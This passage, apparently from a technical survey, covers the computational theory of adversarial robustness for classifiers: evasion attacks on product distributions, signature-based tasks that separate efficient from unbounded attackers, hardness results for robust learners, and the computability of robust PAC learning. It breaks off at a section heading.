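With k = 100 in the same example, the risk rises from 10 per cent to about 10.8 per cent. On uniform bits, the stronger result gives about 14 per cent.

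### Why the attacker has to query distant inputs

A simpler attack tries many inputs close to x until one fools h. Etesami and colleagues proved in 2019 that this attack can take exponentially many queries, even when h is wrong on half of all inputs.

Suppose h errs on the half of all million-bit strings with the fewest 1s. A typical string outside this half has about 340 too many 1s to be in it. If the attacker flips 2,000 random bits of such a string, the flips mostly cancel out, and the number of 1s usually changes by less than 100. The chance of reaching an error is below one in 10^13. An attacker who knew the rule would turn 1s into 0s instead. The proof therefore gives each position a secret value and makes h err when at least half of the bits match their secret values, so the attacker does not know which way to flip each bit.

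Choosing each query based on earlier answers does not help if all the queries stay close to x. Until the attacker finds an error, every answer is "no error here", so it could have fixed all its queries in advance. MUCIO avoids this problem because its random completions are mostly far from x. They show which value of a block makes errors more common across the whole space, and the attacker uses this to choose a few changes to x.

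### What the theorem does not cover

In the abstract of the 2018 version, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody described "strong barriers" to basing robustness on computational hardness. In the version published in 2019, they wrote of "some barriers" and limited the claim about evasion to specific spaces.

**Dependent features.** The coin-tossing attacks also work when messages depend on earlier ones, but this result does not extend to test inputs with dependent features. Suppose all n bits are copies of one fair coin toss, and h errs only on the string of all 1s. In a protocol, an attacker can produce that string by changing the first message to 1, because every later party then sends 1 too. In an evasion attack on 000…0, changing the first bit leaves the others unchanged, so even an unbounded attacker needs n flips. The attack is this hard because the distribution is not concentrated. *Classifying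 the Concentration of the Boolean Cube for Dependent Distributions* (2024) uses the same distribution to show how concentration fails when the probability is split between widely separated regions.

**Other distances.** The theorem covers Gaussian inputs only if the attacker may replace a coordinate with any value, so it does not apply to an attacker who can shift every pixel by 8/255. Etesami and colleagues extended their 2019 result to Gaussian inputs with *l1 distance*, the sum of the absolute changes. They represent each coordinate by n random bits, whose number of 1s is approximately Gaussian, and attack the bits. This gives a budget of order √(n·ln(1/(μγ))), which is the best possible up to a constant.

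For l2 distance, there is still a large gap between the budget bounds for the two kinds of attacker. An unbounded attacker can raise the risk from 0.1 to 0.9 with a budget of about 2.6, whatever the number of coordinates n. A polynomial-time attacker needs at most about n^(1/4) times logarithmic factors, where n^(1/4) is about 32 for a million coordinates. This weaker bound comes from applying the Hamming attack directly, which changes about √n coordinates by a moderate amount each instead of changing all of them slightly.

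For n = 1,000,000 and ρ = 0.9, the original theorem gives no guarantee when the initial error μ is below about 0.35 per cent. MUCIO works for any μ of at least one over a polynomial, and at μ = 0.000001 it needs about 5,300 changes on average. But its running time grows with 1/μ, because it must first find some errors by sampling. If the inputs are a million random bits and h errs exactly when the first 400 match a secret string, an unbounded attacker needs 200 flips on average, while an attacker with only oracle access has to guess the 400 bits.

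The results compare guarantees for the worst error region, so the two attackers can still need different budgets against a particular classifier, as the same example shows. If h also errs on the 10 per cent of strings with the fewest 1s, a polynomial-time attacker can reach a risk of 0.9 with 1,280 flips per input. The unbounded attacker still needs only about 200 flips on average, because it knows the secret string.

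An attacker needs access to the true concept c to estimate a, because the estimate requires the true label of every random completion, including inputs that nobody has ever labelled. Without c, it can still attack the classifier's predictions. Mahloujifar and Mahmoody point out that their method also works for prediction-change risk, where the attacker steers x towards inputs that h gives a chosen label and needs to query only h. If h gives that label to half of all inputs and n = 1,000,000, MUCIO needs about 1,180 changes on average. The new prediction is wrong only if the true label of the changed input differs from it, and the attacker cannot check this without c.

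## Where polynomial-time attackers do much worse

The efficient attacks on product distributions rely on independence, which lets the attacker change one block of an input without making the other blocks less plausible. Garg and colleagues built tasks without this independence by attaching a digital signature to every input. On these tasks, a polynomial-time attacker who may change a constant fraction of the bits does barely better than one who changes nothing. An attacker with unlimited computing power needs far fewer changes to succeed.

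### Signatures and codes

A *digital signature scheme* generates a private *signing key*, which is used to sign messages, and a public *verification key*, which anyone can use to check that a signature matches a message. The scheme is secure if a polynomial-time attacker who knows the verification key and has seen one signed message has only a negligible chance of producing a valid signature on a different message, called a *forgery*. An unbounded attacker can always forge by trying every possible signature until one passes. Secure schemes exist if one-way functions exist.

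An *error-correcting code* adds redundancy to a message so that a decoder can recover it after some bits have changed. A simple code repeats every bit five times, and the decoder takes the majority of each five. This corrects any two changes but fails if three copies of the same bit change. Better codes can recover the message after changes to any, say, 10 per cent of the bits, while lengthening it only by a constant factor.

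### Building the signed task

The first construction starts from any classification problem and a classifier h whose ordinary risk is α. An attacker with budget b can raise this risk to β. For example, the spam filter from the start of the report has an ordinary risk of 0.01, and a single flip raises it to at least 0.5.

The simplest idea is to sign every input x and attach the signature σ. A new classifier checks the signature and outputs h(x) if it is valid and ⋆ if not. An attacker who replaces x with some x' that fools h also needs a valid signature on x'.

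Using one key pair for all inputs, however, has three problems. First, the classifier needs the verification key, but a learner receives only examples. If the definition allowed extra information, somebody could give the learner a robust classifier. Second, nobody without the signing key could generate new examples. Third, as with a fixed secret string s, some small attacking circuit would contain the signing key and could sign anything.

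Garg and colleagues therefore generate a fresh key pair for every example and attach the verification key to the input. Anyone can now generate examples, and the classifier can read the verification key from the input. But the attacker can also generate a key pair, sign x' with it and substitute its own verification key.

Encoding the verification key with an error-correcting code prevents this substitution. The full input is (x, σ, K), where K is the n-bit encoding of the verification key. If the code corrects any θn changes, an attacker with a budget of θn cannot alter the key that the classifier decodes.

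The signature length ℓ must be long enough to stop a polynomial-time attacker but short enough that an unbounded attacker needs few changes. If signatures had 10·log₂ n bits, there would be only n^10 of them, and a polynomial-time attacker could try them all. If they were as long as K, an unbounded attacker might need about as many changes as the code can correct. Garg and colleagues use signatures whose length is a power of log n. For example, (log₂ n)² is about 397 bits when n is a million. Signatures this short require the stronger-than-usual assumption that some one-way functions take exponential time to invert. With ordinary one-way functions, a designer could still get signatures of √n bits, which is also far below θn, by choosing smaller keys.

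### Why only the unbounded attacker succeeds

Suppose a polynomial-time attacker makes at most θn changes and submits (x', σ', K'). The classifier decodes K' to the original verification key. If σ' is not a valid signature on x' under that key, the classifier outputs ⋆ and the attacker loses. If σ' is valid and x' = x, the classifier outputs h(x), which is wrong with probability α. If σ' is valid and x' ≠ x, the attacker has forged a signature. The attacker therefore wins with probability at most α plus its probability of forging a signature.

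To show that the second term is negligible, we turn the attacker into a forger. The forger receives a verification key, draws an example x, requests a signature on x, and gives the attacker x, the signature and an encoding of the key. If h is efficient to compute and the original distribution is efficient to sample, the forger can answer the attacker's queries and supply new examples itself. Whenever the attacker submits a valid signature on a new x', the forger has broken the signature scheme. If the scheme is secure, this happens with negligible probability.

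An unbounded attacker keeps K unchanged and uses b changes to turn x into an x' that h misclassifies. It then finds a valid signature on x' by exhaustive search and writes it over σ with at most ℓ more changes. So a budget of b + ℓ gives a risk of at least β.

In the spam example, let n be a million and suppose the code corrects errors in 10 per cent of the bits. A polynomial-time attacker who can make 100,000 changes can raise the risk to at most 0.01 plus a negligible amount. A computationally unbounded attacker can raise it to 0.5 with at most 398 changes.

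This classifier contains no secret, unlike the earlier one with the hidden string s. It gets its keys from each input and does not contain the signing key, so the proof also covers white-box attackers.

### What the rejection symbol adds

Being allowed to reject inputs gives the defender only a limited advantage against unbounded attackers. *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (2021) shows how to turn a classifier that rejects attacks within distance b into one that always outputs a label and resists attacks within b/2. Given an input x', the new classifier searches everything within b/2 of x' for a point that the old classifier accepts, and outputs the old classifier's label for that point. The original input x is within b/2 of x', so an accepted point usually exists. Every such point is within b of x, so the old classifier labels it correctly.

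This search may take exponential time, so the conversion does not apply to results about computational robustness. On the signed task it would do harm, because the points near x' include inputs with a different message and a valid signature. No polynomial-time attacker could find these inputs, but the exhaustive search would find them and might output their labels.

### A classifier that must always answer

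The first construction works only if the classifier can output ⋆ to reject an input. If it had to output a default label such as 0 whenever the signature failed, an attacker could cause an error on any input with label 1 by damaging its signature. Garg and colleagues therefore gave a second construction for classifiers that cannot reject inputs.

In this task, each input consists of an encoded message x, an encoded verification key and n copies of a string σ. In half of the inputs, σ is a valid signature on x and the label is 1. In the rest, σ is a random string that is not a valid signature and the label is 0. The classifier decodes the message and the key and outputs 1 if at least one of the n copies is valid. It makes no errors when there is no attacker.

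The repetition protects inputs with label 1. With only one copy, changing a bit or two would usually invalidate it. With n copies, the attacker must damage every one, which takes at least n changes, but the budget is only θn. The message needs a code because changing one bit of an unprotected message could invalidate all the copies.

For an input with label 0, the attacker needs only one valid copy. The input contains no valid signature, so a polynomial-time attacker has to forge one, and its success probability is negligible. An unbounded attacker finds a valid signature by exhaustive search and writes it over one copy with at most ℓ changes. It succeeds on every input with label 0, so the classifier outputs 1 whatever the label, and the risk is 1/2.

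Encoding the signature instead of repeating it would protect inputs with label 1 equally well. But the unbounded attacker would then also need many changes to add a valid signature, so the gap between the two attackers would disappear.

The table again uses n = 1,000,000, ℓ = 397 and a code that corrects 10 per cent of the bits.

| | First construction, with the spam filter | Second construction |
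|---|---|---|
| Input length | About 1 million bits | About 399 million bits |
| Ordinary risk | 0.01 | 0 |
| Risk from polynomial-time attackers with 100,000 changes | At most 0.01 plus a negligible amount | Negligible |
| Risk from unbounded attackers | At least 0.5 with 398 changes | 0.5 with 397 changes |

The second construction protects against changes to a much smaller share of the input. The 100,000 changes are nearly 10 per cent of the bits in the first construction but only 0.025 per cent in the second.

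### A gap for one classifier or for the whole task

These theorems are about particular classifiers, and a better classifier may exist for the same task. In the second construction, for example, a different classifier could output 1 when most of the n copies are valid and 0 otherwise. An attacker with θn changes can alter at most θn copies, which is less than half, so this classifier has a risk of 0 even against attackers with unlimited computation.

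The second result also depends on judging errors against the original label. The error-region condition instead requires the true label of an input with one valid copy and n − 1 invalid ones, and the distribution never produces such an input. If the true concept is "at least one copy is valid", the classifier equals the concept and its error-region risk is 0. If the true concept is "most copies are valid", an unbounded attacker still causes errors on half of all inputs.

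Garg and colleagues get a result about a whole task by applying the first construction to problems on which no efficient learner is robust. Every efficient learner is still vulnerable to unbounded attackers, although a computationally robust classifier exists.

### Why the attack on independent inputs fails here

On a product distribution with a million coordinates and an error rate of 1 per cent, MUCIO, the algorithm of Etesami and colleagues, needs about 3,000 changes on average to succeed almost always. On signed inputs of about the same length, 100,000 changes barely help a polynomial-time attacker. The two results are consistent because the parts of a signed input, unlike the independent coordinates of a product distribution, depend strongly on each other. For example, hardly any strings are valid signatures once x and the verification key are fixed.

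MUCIO's way of choosing changes fails because of this dependence. It evaluates each change using random completions of the input, and for a changed message x' these would include a signature on x'. Changing x to x' would therefore appear to lead to an error, but the actual input still contains the signature on x, so the classifier would output ⋆.

The coin-tossing version of the attack does handle dependence, because later messages adapt to each change. For signed inputs, the attacker would have to change the message before the signer signs it. One flip is then enough to get spam past the filter with a valid signature.

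### From a gap back to hard problems

Both constructions assume that some computations are hard. Garg and colleagues also proved that, conversely, a gap between the two kinds of attacker requires such an assumption. Suppose a polynomial-time learner has computational risk at most α and risk at least β against unbounded attackers, where β − α is at least one over some polynomial. Suppose also that the data can be sampled and distances checked efficiently. Then NP, the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check, contains problems that are hard on average, in the sense that an efficient algorithm can generate logical formulas that nearly always have a solution, but polynomial-size circuits find one with only negligible probability.

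The proof turns the security game into a Boolean satisfiability problem. The challenger trains h and draws a test example (x, y). An adversarial example is then any x' that satisfies "x' is within distance b of x, and h(x') ≠ y". This condition can be checked in polynomial time for a given x', so the Cook–Levin theorem gives a Boolean formula whose solutions correspond to the adversarial examples. A solution exists with probability at least β, but a polynomial-time solver finds one with probability at most about α.

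Such formulas are not yet hard enough, because some have no solution and the solver can solve some of the others. Suppose α = 0.2 and β = 0.6. We generate 1,000 independent formulas and ask for solutions to at least 400 of them. About 600 or more have solutions, so this is almost certainly possible. The solver finds solutions to at most about 200 on average. If it did better, an attacker could beat the assumed risk of 0.2 by hiding its target formula at a random position among 999 others. By Markov's inequality, the solver therefore reaches 400 in at most about half of batches.

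The last step is to ask for solutions to many independent batches at once. An argument going back to Yao (1982) shows that the probability of solving all of them becomes negligible, even for a solver that works on them together. All the batches still have solutions with probability close to 1.

For the proof to work, computational risk must be defined against white-box attackers, because the formula contains a full description of h. If attackers had only black-box access, the classifier with the secret string s would be a counterexample, because its gap needs no unproved assumption, yet anyone who sees the formula can read s in it and solve the formula immediately.

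If P = NP, the gap would disappear for attackers with white-box access, since they could write down the formula and solve it efficiently. Any proof of such a gap must therefore either rely on an unproved assumption or prove that P ≠ NP.

### One-way functions

Cryptography needs hard problems that can be generated together with their solutions. Degwekar, Nakkiran and Vaikuntanathan (2019) explain in *Computational Limitations in Robust Classification and Win-Win Results* that a one-way function requires this, while average-case hardness requires only a way to generate the problems. In the signature tasks, whoever creates an example briefly holds the signing key and can also sign an adversarial example. The procedure in the converse proof, by contrast, generates each formula without determining whether it has a solution.

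Garg and colleagues left open whether every gap of this kind yields one-way functions. A similar question has been settled for *Bloom filters*, compact records of a set that answer membership questions but occasionally report that an item is in the set when it is not. According to *Bloom Filters in Adversarial Environments* (2014), filters that resist efficient attackers exist if and only if one-way functions do. Without one-way functions, an attacker could use a filter's answers to find a memory state consistent with them. A white-box attacker already has the complete classifier, so this argument does not carry over directly.

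Głuch, Nagarajan and colleagues (2024), in *The Good, the Bad and the Ugly*, came closer for a different kind of attack, in which one attacker fools every efficient defender with inputs that look natural. They proved that any learnable task with such an attack yields two very different distributions that efficient algorithms cannot tell apart. If both distributions can be sampled efficiently, pseudorandom generators, and hence one-way functions, are known to exist. But sampling these distributions requires examples from the learning task, so Głuch and colleagues consider it unclear whether pseudorandom generators follow.

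### How artificial are the tasks?

Garg and colleagues designed these tasks to produce a gap, and photographs and emails do not normally come with a fresh verification key in an error-correcting code, so the result may not carry over to natural tasks. They raise this objection themselves and reply that nobody had previously proved that computational hardness could help robust learning at all. They also argue that a high-dimensional input has exponentially many possible perturbations, so searching them could be infeasible on natural tasks too.

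The first reply is sound, because one example refutes the claim that hardness can never help. The second is weaker, because product distributions also allow exponentially many perturbations, and MUCIO still finds successful ones in polynomial time.

The first construction has little practical value as a defence. A designer who can add n bits to every input could use them to store an encoded copy of x. The classifier would decode the copy and apply h to it, keeping its risk at α for any budget up to θn, even against unbounded attackers. The signature matters for the proof because it leaves a weakness that only an unbounded attacker can exploit.

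Signatures also protect an input only from changes made after somebody has signed it. A spammer writes the message, so they can sign the altered version. If somebody puts stickers on a stop sign, the car's camera will sign a photograph that includes the stickers.

For ordinary neural networks, the known hardness results concern the worst case. Marro and Lombardi (*Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification*, 2023) proved that it is NP-complete to decide whether a ReLU network, a standard kind of neural network, has an adversarial example within a given distance of an input. Their proof constructs networks that compute Boolean formulas, regardless of how likely such networks are to arise in practice. Polynomial-time attackers do much worse than unbounded ones only if finding adversarial examples is hard on average, and Marro and Lombardi say that average-case hardness remains very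 difficult to prove except in special cases.

Their experiments suggest that the gap is small for some real classifiers. On small networks trained on MNIST and CIFAR-10, they compared seven fast attacks with an exact method that finds the nearest adversarial example. The best result from the seven attacks overestimated the distance by 2.04 to 4.65 per cent on average. If the nearest adversarial example is at distance 0.100, the fast attacks would typically find one at about 0.102 to 0.105. The two methods would then disagree only on inputs whose nearest adversarial example is just inside the budget. The gap could still be larger for large networks, where the exact method is too slow to check.

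It is also unclear what a proof for natural tasks would have to cover. *Adversarial examples from computational constraints* (2018), which studies limits on the learner instead of the attacker, calls the idea of a natural distribution fuzzy and notes that researchers have not agreed on one even for images. Recent theory still relies on specially built tasks. *Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?* shows how to turn any classification task into one where a single attack fools all sufficiently limited defenders, but the construction attaches encrypted bits to the inputs.

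### Secret keys for real images

Some researchers have tried to make attacks on image classifiers computationally hard by giving the classifier a secret key. In *Block-wise Image Transformation with Secret Key for Adversarially Robust Defense* (2020), the key determines how the system transforms each image before classifying it. An attacker without the key cannot compute the correct gradients, which many attacks use to choose how to change the image. The paper reports that the defence withstood attackers who tried to guess the key, combined results from 30 different keys or trained a substitute network with a key of their own.

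*Hindering Adversarial Attacks with Implicit Neural Representations* (2022) describes its key-based defence, LINAC, as an attempt to use computational hardness. On CIFAR-10, LINAC held up against a wide range of existing attacks, including versions adapted to it, but the researchers then designed a new attack that found more adversarial examples. *Hindering Adversarial Attacks with Multiple Encrypted Patch Embeddings* (2023) acknowledges that carefully designed attacks could bypass an earlier key-based defence, and proposes a version with several keys that is practical for ImageNet, a much larger image dataset.

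The evidence for these defences is experimental and depends on the key staying secret. More importantly, an attacker may be able to fool the classifier without finding the key, so attacks may be easy even if the key is hard to find. In the signature constructions, by contrast, any attack that raises the error noticeably above the ordinary risk can also be used to forge signatures.

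## Computing limits on the learner and the defender

In the signature tasks, limits on the attacker's computing power protect the classifier. The learner's computing power is also limited, which hurts the defender because a robust classifier may exist that no feasible training method can find.

Limits on the attacker's computing power are easy to confuse with limits on the learner's, since researchers study both with cryptographic constructions. Garg and colleagues fix a classifier and ask whether an efficient attacker can find its adversarial examples. This section mostly covers whether an efficient learner can find a classifier that resists attack, even when the attack may be trivial. In several of the tasks below, the attacker overwrites the same bit every time without looking at the classifier.

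### Four explanations of vulnerability

In *Adversarial examples from computational constraints*, Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn listed four mutually exclusive explanations for why all the classifiers known in 2018 were vulnerable:

1. No robust classifier exists.
2. A robust classifier exists, but finding it takes too much training data.
3. A modest amount of data is enough to identify a robust classifier, but the computation is infeasible.
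4. An efficient method exists, and nobody has found it yet.

They argue against the first explanation by pointing out that people seem to recognise images robustly, with a low though nonzero error rate. The fourth explanation has since gained some support. In 2018 the best defence classified fewer than half of CIFAR-10 images correctly under small l-infinity attacks, and by 2024 the network of Bartoldson and colleagues classified 73.71 per cent correctly.

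*Adversarial Examples from Cryptographic Pseudo-Random Generators* (Bubeck, Lee and colleagues, 2018) points out a missing case. A robust classifier might exist, and it might even be possible to write down its definition, but computing its output on a single input could take too long. The paper therefore changes the first explanation to "no efficiently computable robust classifier exists".

### Enough data but too much computation

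Suppose the learner has a list of N classifiers, knows that one of them is robust for the task, and runs RERM on the list. Let N = 2^3,072, with one yes-or-no choice for each number in a CIFAR-10 photograph. The counting formula from the start of the report gives about 43,000 examples for a robust risk of 5 per cent with 99 per cent confidence, but testing all 2^3,072 classifiers is impossible.

*Adversarial examples from computational constraints* proves a version of this result in which the best classifier on the list has a robust risk of r instead of 0. Reaching a robust risk of r + ε then takes on the order of ((r + ε)/ε²)·ln N examples. For continuous families of tasks, N is the number of representatives needed to approximate every member. This number is at most exponential if, for example, a neural network with bounded weights generates the inputs in each class.

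This is evidence against the second explanation, as long as the list is not too long. It also applies to the Gaussian model of Schmidt and colleagues, in which robust learning takes far more examples than ordinary learning. That model is essentially a family of 2^n tasks, so on the order of n examples are enough.

### Learners that use only averages

Nobody knows how to prove outright that a natural learning task is infeasible for all efficient algorithms. Theorists therefore either assume that some other problem is hard or restrict the kind of algorithm. Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn used Kearns's *statistical query* model, in which the learner submits a function ψ(x, y) with values between 0 and 1 and receives its average over the distribution, with an error of at most τ. The learner has no access to individual examples, but it can, for instance, estimate the share of inputs with label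 1 and a first coordinate above 0.3.

A learner can simulate T queries of tolerance τ with about T/τ² ordinary examples, so 1,000 queries at τ = 0.01 require about ten million examples. Most standard learning methods fit the statistical query model, including logistic regression and stochastic gradient descent, the usual way to train neural networks.

For any l2 budget M, they constructed a task on n real coordinates with three properties:

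- An ordinary learner can solve it in polynomial time.
- With unlimited time, a polynomial number of examples is enough to learn a classifier that is robust at budget M.
- A statistical-query learner needs exponentially many queries to be robust at any budget, however small, even if τ is exponentially small.

The construction hides the difference between the classes in a few unknown directions. A simplified version has one hidden direction, along which inputs in class 0 are −1 or 1 with equal probability. Inputs in class 1 are 0 with probability 1/2, and −√2 or √2 with probability 1/4 each. Both classes have mean 0, variance 1 and third moment 0, like a standard normal distribution, and their moments first differ at the fourth (1 against 2). In every perpendicular direction, both classes are exactly normal. Anyone who knows the hidden direction can easily separate the classes, because their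 values along it are at least 0.41 apart. Averages of x, x² or x³ don't help a learner who doesn't know it, because they are the same for both classes in any direction. In the real construction, many more moments match and the hidden part has many dimensions, which allows a larger distance between the classes.

An extra coordinate reveals the label, which makes ordinary learning easy, but its values are so close together that an attacker can overwrite it within the budget.

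The statistical query model leaves out some algorithms, such as nearest-neighbour methods, which compare a new input with individual training examples. Some problems also take exponentially many statistical queries but have fast algorithms outside the model. The classic case is learning parity functions, because a learner that sees individual examples can find the relevant bits by solving linear equations. According to Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn, all the known exceptions involve linear equations over finite fields. Their own task uses real numbers, so they expect that no efficient algorithm can solve it, but they could not prove this.

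### Pseudorandom strings

Bubeck and colleagues replaced the restricted model with a cryptographic assumption. A *pseudorandom generator* stretches a short random seed into a longer string that no efficient algorithm can tell from a truly random one. Let class 0 consist of random n-bit strings, and let class 1 consist of the outputs of a generator with n/2-bit seeds.

With n = 1,000, the generator has at most 2^500 outputs among 2^1,000 strings. One classifier outputs 1 when its input is within 50 flips of some generator output. An attacker with 50 flips can never fool it on class 1. On class 0 the attacker succeeds only if the original string is within 100 flips of an output, which happens with probability below one in a billion because the outputs are so sparse. The classifier is therefore very robust, but computing it means searching through up to 2^500 seeds. By the definition of a pseudorandom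 generator, no efficient classifier does noticeably better than guessing, even without an attacker. The original list omits this case, in which a robust classifier exists but no efficient one does.

A task with an efficient robust classifier can be built from a generator with a *trapdoor*, a secret that makes its outputs recognisable. The Blum–Blum–Shub generator takes repeated square roots modulo N = pq, where p and q are large primes, and outputs one bit at each step. The trapdoor is the pair p and q. Without it, the outputs look random if the *quadratic residuosity assumption* holds, which is roughly that it is hard to tell squares from non-squares modulo N without knowing its factors. A learner with unlimited time can try every pair of primes, and needs only about as many examples as the secret has bits. Under the same assumption, an efficient learner cannot do better than chance. If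 an extra coordinate reveals the label, ordinary learning becomes easy, but robust learning remains infeasible.

Degwekar and colleagues found that the trapdoor classifier is efficient only against a constant number of flips, although Bubeck and colleagues had described it as both efficient and robust to very large perturbations. The trapdoor recognises only exact outputs, so the classifier has to undo the attacker's changes by trying every possible set of flips, and the number of sets grows quickly with the budget. In 2019, it was an open question in computational number theory whether some trapdoor allows efficient recovery from more flips.

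### Adding an error-correcting code

Degwekar and colleagues solved this problem with an error-correcting code. Their task uses a *pseudorandom function* F, which has a secret key and which no efficient algorithm can distinguish from a random function without that key. Such functions exist if one-way functions do. Each example has a random string z and a label y. The input is the bit y followed by an encoding of both z and one more bit. That extra bit is F(z) when y = 0 and the opposite bit when y = 1.

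Ordinary learning is easy because a classifier can read the label bit. If the attacker sets that bit to 0 in every input, recovering the label requires predicting F(z), which no efficient learner can do noticeably better than guessing. A classifier that contains the key can decode the rest of the input, compute F(z) and compare it with the encoded bit. This classifier is efficient and tolerates changes to one eighth of the input, or 1,250 flips in a 10,000-bit input. No efficient learner can find a classifier that withstands even one flip.

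Replacing F with a function that is hard to compute on average leaves the task with no efficient robust classifier, though an inefficient one still exists. This version requires no cryptographic assumption because a truly random function is hard enough, but generating examples may then be infeasible.

In both versions, an efficient learner can read the labels but cannot generate new examples of a known class. Degwekar and colleagues show that robust learning can fail even when the learner has learned the distribution well enough to generate new examples. Their task is based on a linear code, a set of strings in which certain groups of bits always contain an even number of 1s. Each such rule is a *parity check*. Class 0 consists of the strings in the code, and class 1 of the same strings with every bit flipped. From enough examples, a learner can work out the whole code by solving linear equations,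 and can then classify unaltered inputs and generate any number of new ones.

The robust classifier uses a secret set of checks that each involve only a few bits. For example, with n = 3,600, inputs have 8n = 28,800 bits and there are 3,600 checks on 19 bits each. A string in class 0 passes every check, and a string in class 1 fails every check, because flipping all 19 bits in a check changes their parity. Each bit appears in at most 19 checks, so an attacker with 60 flips can alter at most 1,140 results, less than a third of the total, and a majority vote still gives the right class. The checks that the learner finds typically involve about half of all the bits, so even a few random flips make their results unreliable. Telling the classes apart after about √n/3 random flips is infeasible for large n if *learning parity with noise*, a standard problem in cryptography, is hard.

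### Starting from any hard learning problem

Gourdeau and colleagues gave a simpler proof that does not rely on a particular cryptographic problem. It starts with any class of concepts that efficient algorithms cannot PAC learn. Each n-bit input is replaced with a longer one that repeats every bit 2k + 1 times and ends with the label. The new concept ignores the final bit, takes the majority of each group of copies, and applies the old concept to the result.

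An ordinary learner can output a hypothesis that reads the final bit. Suppose an efficient learner could find a hypothesis h that is robust to k flips. Someone could then learn the original class by converting its training examples to the longer form, since their labels are known, and running the robust learner on them. To classify a new input x, they would repeat its bits, append a random bit and apply h. The random bit differs from the true label by at most one flip, so h is still right with high probability. The original class would then have an efficient PAC learner, which it does not, so no efficient learner can find such an h.

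The argument works for both error-region and corrupted-instance risk. An attacker with k flips cannot change the majority of 2k + 1 copies, so truth proximity holds and the two risks are equal. With unlimited time, the number of examples needed for robust learning does not depend on k. But repetition produces inputs of 21,001 bits for n = 1,000 and k = 10, while Gourdeau and colleagues note that a better code would need only about n + k·log n bits, or roughly 1,100.

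The table compares the tasks, including the label bit in each case where the construction uses one.

| Task | Assumption | Flips an efficient robust classifier can tolerate | Flips that defeat every efficient learner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bubeck and colleagues, trapdoor generator | Quadratic residuosity | A constant number | 1 |
| Degwekar and colleagues, encoded function | One-way functions exist | One eighth of the input | 1 |
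| Degwekar and colleagues, linear code | Learning parity with noise is hard | √n of 8n bits | About √n/3 |
| Gourdeau and colleagues, repeated bits | Some class is hard to PAC learn | k, if the original concept is efficient | 1 |

### Would such tasks occur naturally?

Degwekar and colleagues also proved a converse. Suppose an efficient robust classifier exists for a task but no efficient learner can find one. Applying the attacker to random examples of class 0 and class 1 gives two distributions over altered inputs, one for each class. These distributions must be very different, since the robust classifier tells them apart almost every time. But no efficient algorithm can distinguish them, because it would then be a robust classifier that a learner could have found. By a known theorem, two such distributions yield a one-way function if they can be sampled efficiently.

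This conclusion is stronger than that of Garg and colleagues, who showed only that a gap between two kinds of attacker yields problems that are hard on average. Cryptography also requires that whoever generates a problem know its answer. That holds here because whoever generates an altered input chooses its class first.

Degwekar and colleagues would find it very surprising if ordinary image classification produced one-way functions. Their optimistic reading, which would be the fourth explanation, is that when a natural task has a robust classifier, an efficient way to learn it also exists but hasn't been discovered yet.

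However, their converse depends on a demanding definition of hardness, in which a single efficient attacker, chosen in advance, must reduce every efficiently learned classifier to guessing. Most attacks on neural networks instead search for the weaknesses of one particular network. Degwekar and colleagues do not know whether hardness against attackers tailored to a particular classifier implies any cryptography, so robust image classification could still be infeasible to learn without that hardness yielding a one-way function.

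The definition also explains an apparent conflict with Gourdeau and colleagues, who say their assumption is slightly weaker than the existence of one-way functions. A class is hard to PAC learn if every efficient learner fails on some concept and distribution, which may differ for each learner. The converse needs a way to generate random tasks on which every efficient learner fails.

### Tasks that no program can learn robustly

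In all these results, a slow learner can eventually succeed by RERM or some other exhaustive search. Gourdeau and colleagues pointed out that with real-valued inputs even unlimited time may not be enough, because each ball contains infinitely many points to check. If the inputs are rational numbers, a program can check the points one by one and will eventually find a harmful one if it exists, but it will never stop if there is none.

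The halting problem gives an example. No program can decide, for every computer program i, whether i ever stops. Suppose the attacker can replace the input i with any pair (i, t), where t is a whole number. Let h output 1 on (i, t) if program i stops within t steps and 0 otherwise, and let h output 0 on i itself. A program can compute h on any input and check whether a replacement is allowed. But when the correct label of i is 0, the attacker can make h err exactly when program i stops, so no program can compute the robust loss of h on every input.

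In *On the Computability of Robust PAC Learning*, Gourdeau, Lechner and Urner (2024) require the learner to be a program and its hypotheses to be programs that stop on every input, with no limit on running time. They prove that some classes are learnable by a program when there is no attacker, and robustly learnable when the learner can be any mathematical function, but not robustly learnable by a program. The perturbation map in this result is decidable, meaning that a program can check whether a replacement is allowed.

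They also showed that a computable robust loss is neither necessary nor sufficient for robust learning by a program. It is not necessary because, if the class contains only the hypothesis h from the halting example, the learner can output h without evaluating anything and still match the best hypothesis in the class. To show that it is not sufficient, they used classes whose robust loss is computable but for which no program carries out RERM in the agnostic setting. This limits the sample bounds of Montasser and of Hanneke and Shaeiri, whose learners call RERM many times. For such a class, the bounds still apply to a learner defined as a function from samples to hypotheses, but the constructions no longer give a program that computes that function.

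In ordinary PAC learning, the VC dimension determines which classes are learnable. Gourdeau and colleagues looked for a similar quantity for robust learning by a program. They defined a computable version of the *robust shattering dimension*, which measures how many overlapping pairs of perturbation sets a class can label robustly in every combination. They proved that a program can learn a class robustly only if the computable version is finite, but that finiteness is not enough.

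### Robust-hard tasks with signatures

The same task can involve limits on both the learner and the attacker. Garg and colleagues call a task *robust-hard* for a budget b if every polynomial-time learner has a high adversarial risk against unbounded attackers with that budget. Their printed definition requires a risk of at least 1 minus a negligible amount, but no task with two labels can meet it, because a classifier that always outputs the more common label has a risk of at most 1/2. The tasks of Degwekar and colleagues guarantee a risk of at least 1/2 minus a negligible amount, which is the highest lower bound possible with two labels.

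A digital signature and an encoded verification key can be added to every input of the robust-hard task with the encoded pseudorandom function, as in the first signature construction. A classifier can then check the signature, output ⋆ if it is invalid and otherwise read the label bit. This classifier makes no errors without an attacker. A polynomial-time attacker can flip the label bit, but the signature covers this bit, so the attacker would have to forge a new signature. The computational risk is therefore negligible. With the numbers used earlier, this holds for budgets of up to 100,000 flips.

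An unbounded attacker needs at most 398 flips against the same classifier, one for the label bit and up to 397 to write a forged signature. No other efficient learner does much better against this attacker. If one did, generating keys and signing each training example and test input would turn it into an efficient robust learner for the original task, and no such learner exists.

Rejecting inputs would not help the learner either. In the original task, the attacker sets every label bit to 0, which leaves inputs with label 0 unchanged. No efficient classifier can tell these unchanged inputs from the altered inputs with label 1, so it has to reject both kinds equally often, and every rejection of an unchanged input counts as an error.

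For this task, every efficient learner fails against unbounded attackers, but a very simple classifier is safe against efficient attackers. A classifier that contains the pseudorandom function's secret key would resist both kinds of attacker, but no efficient learner can find such a classifier.

### Limits on both sides

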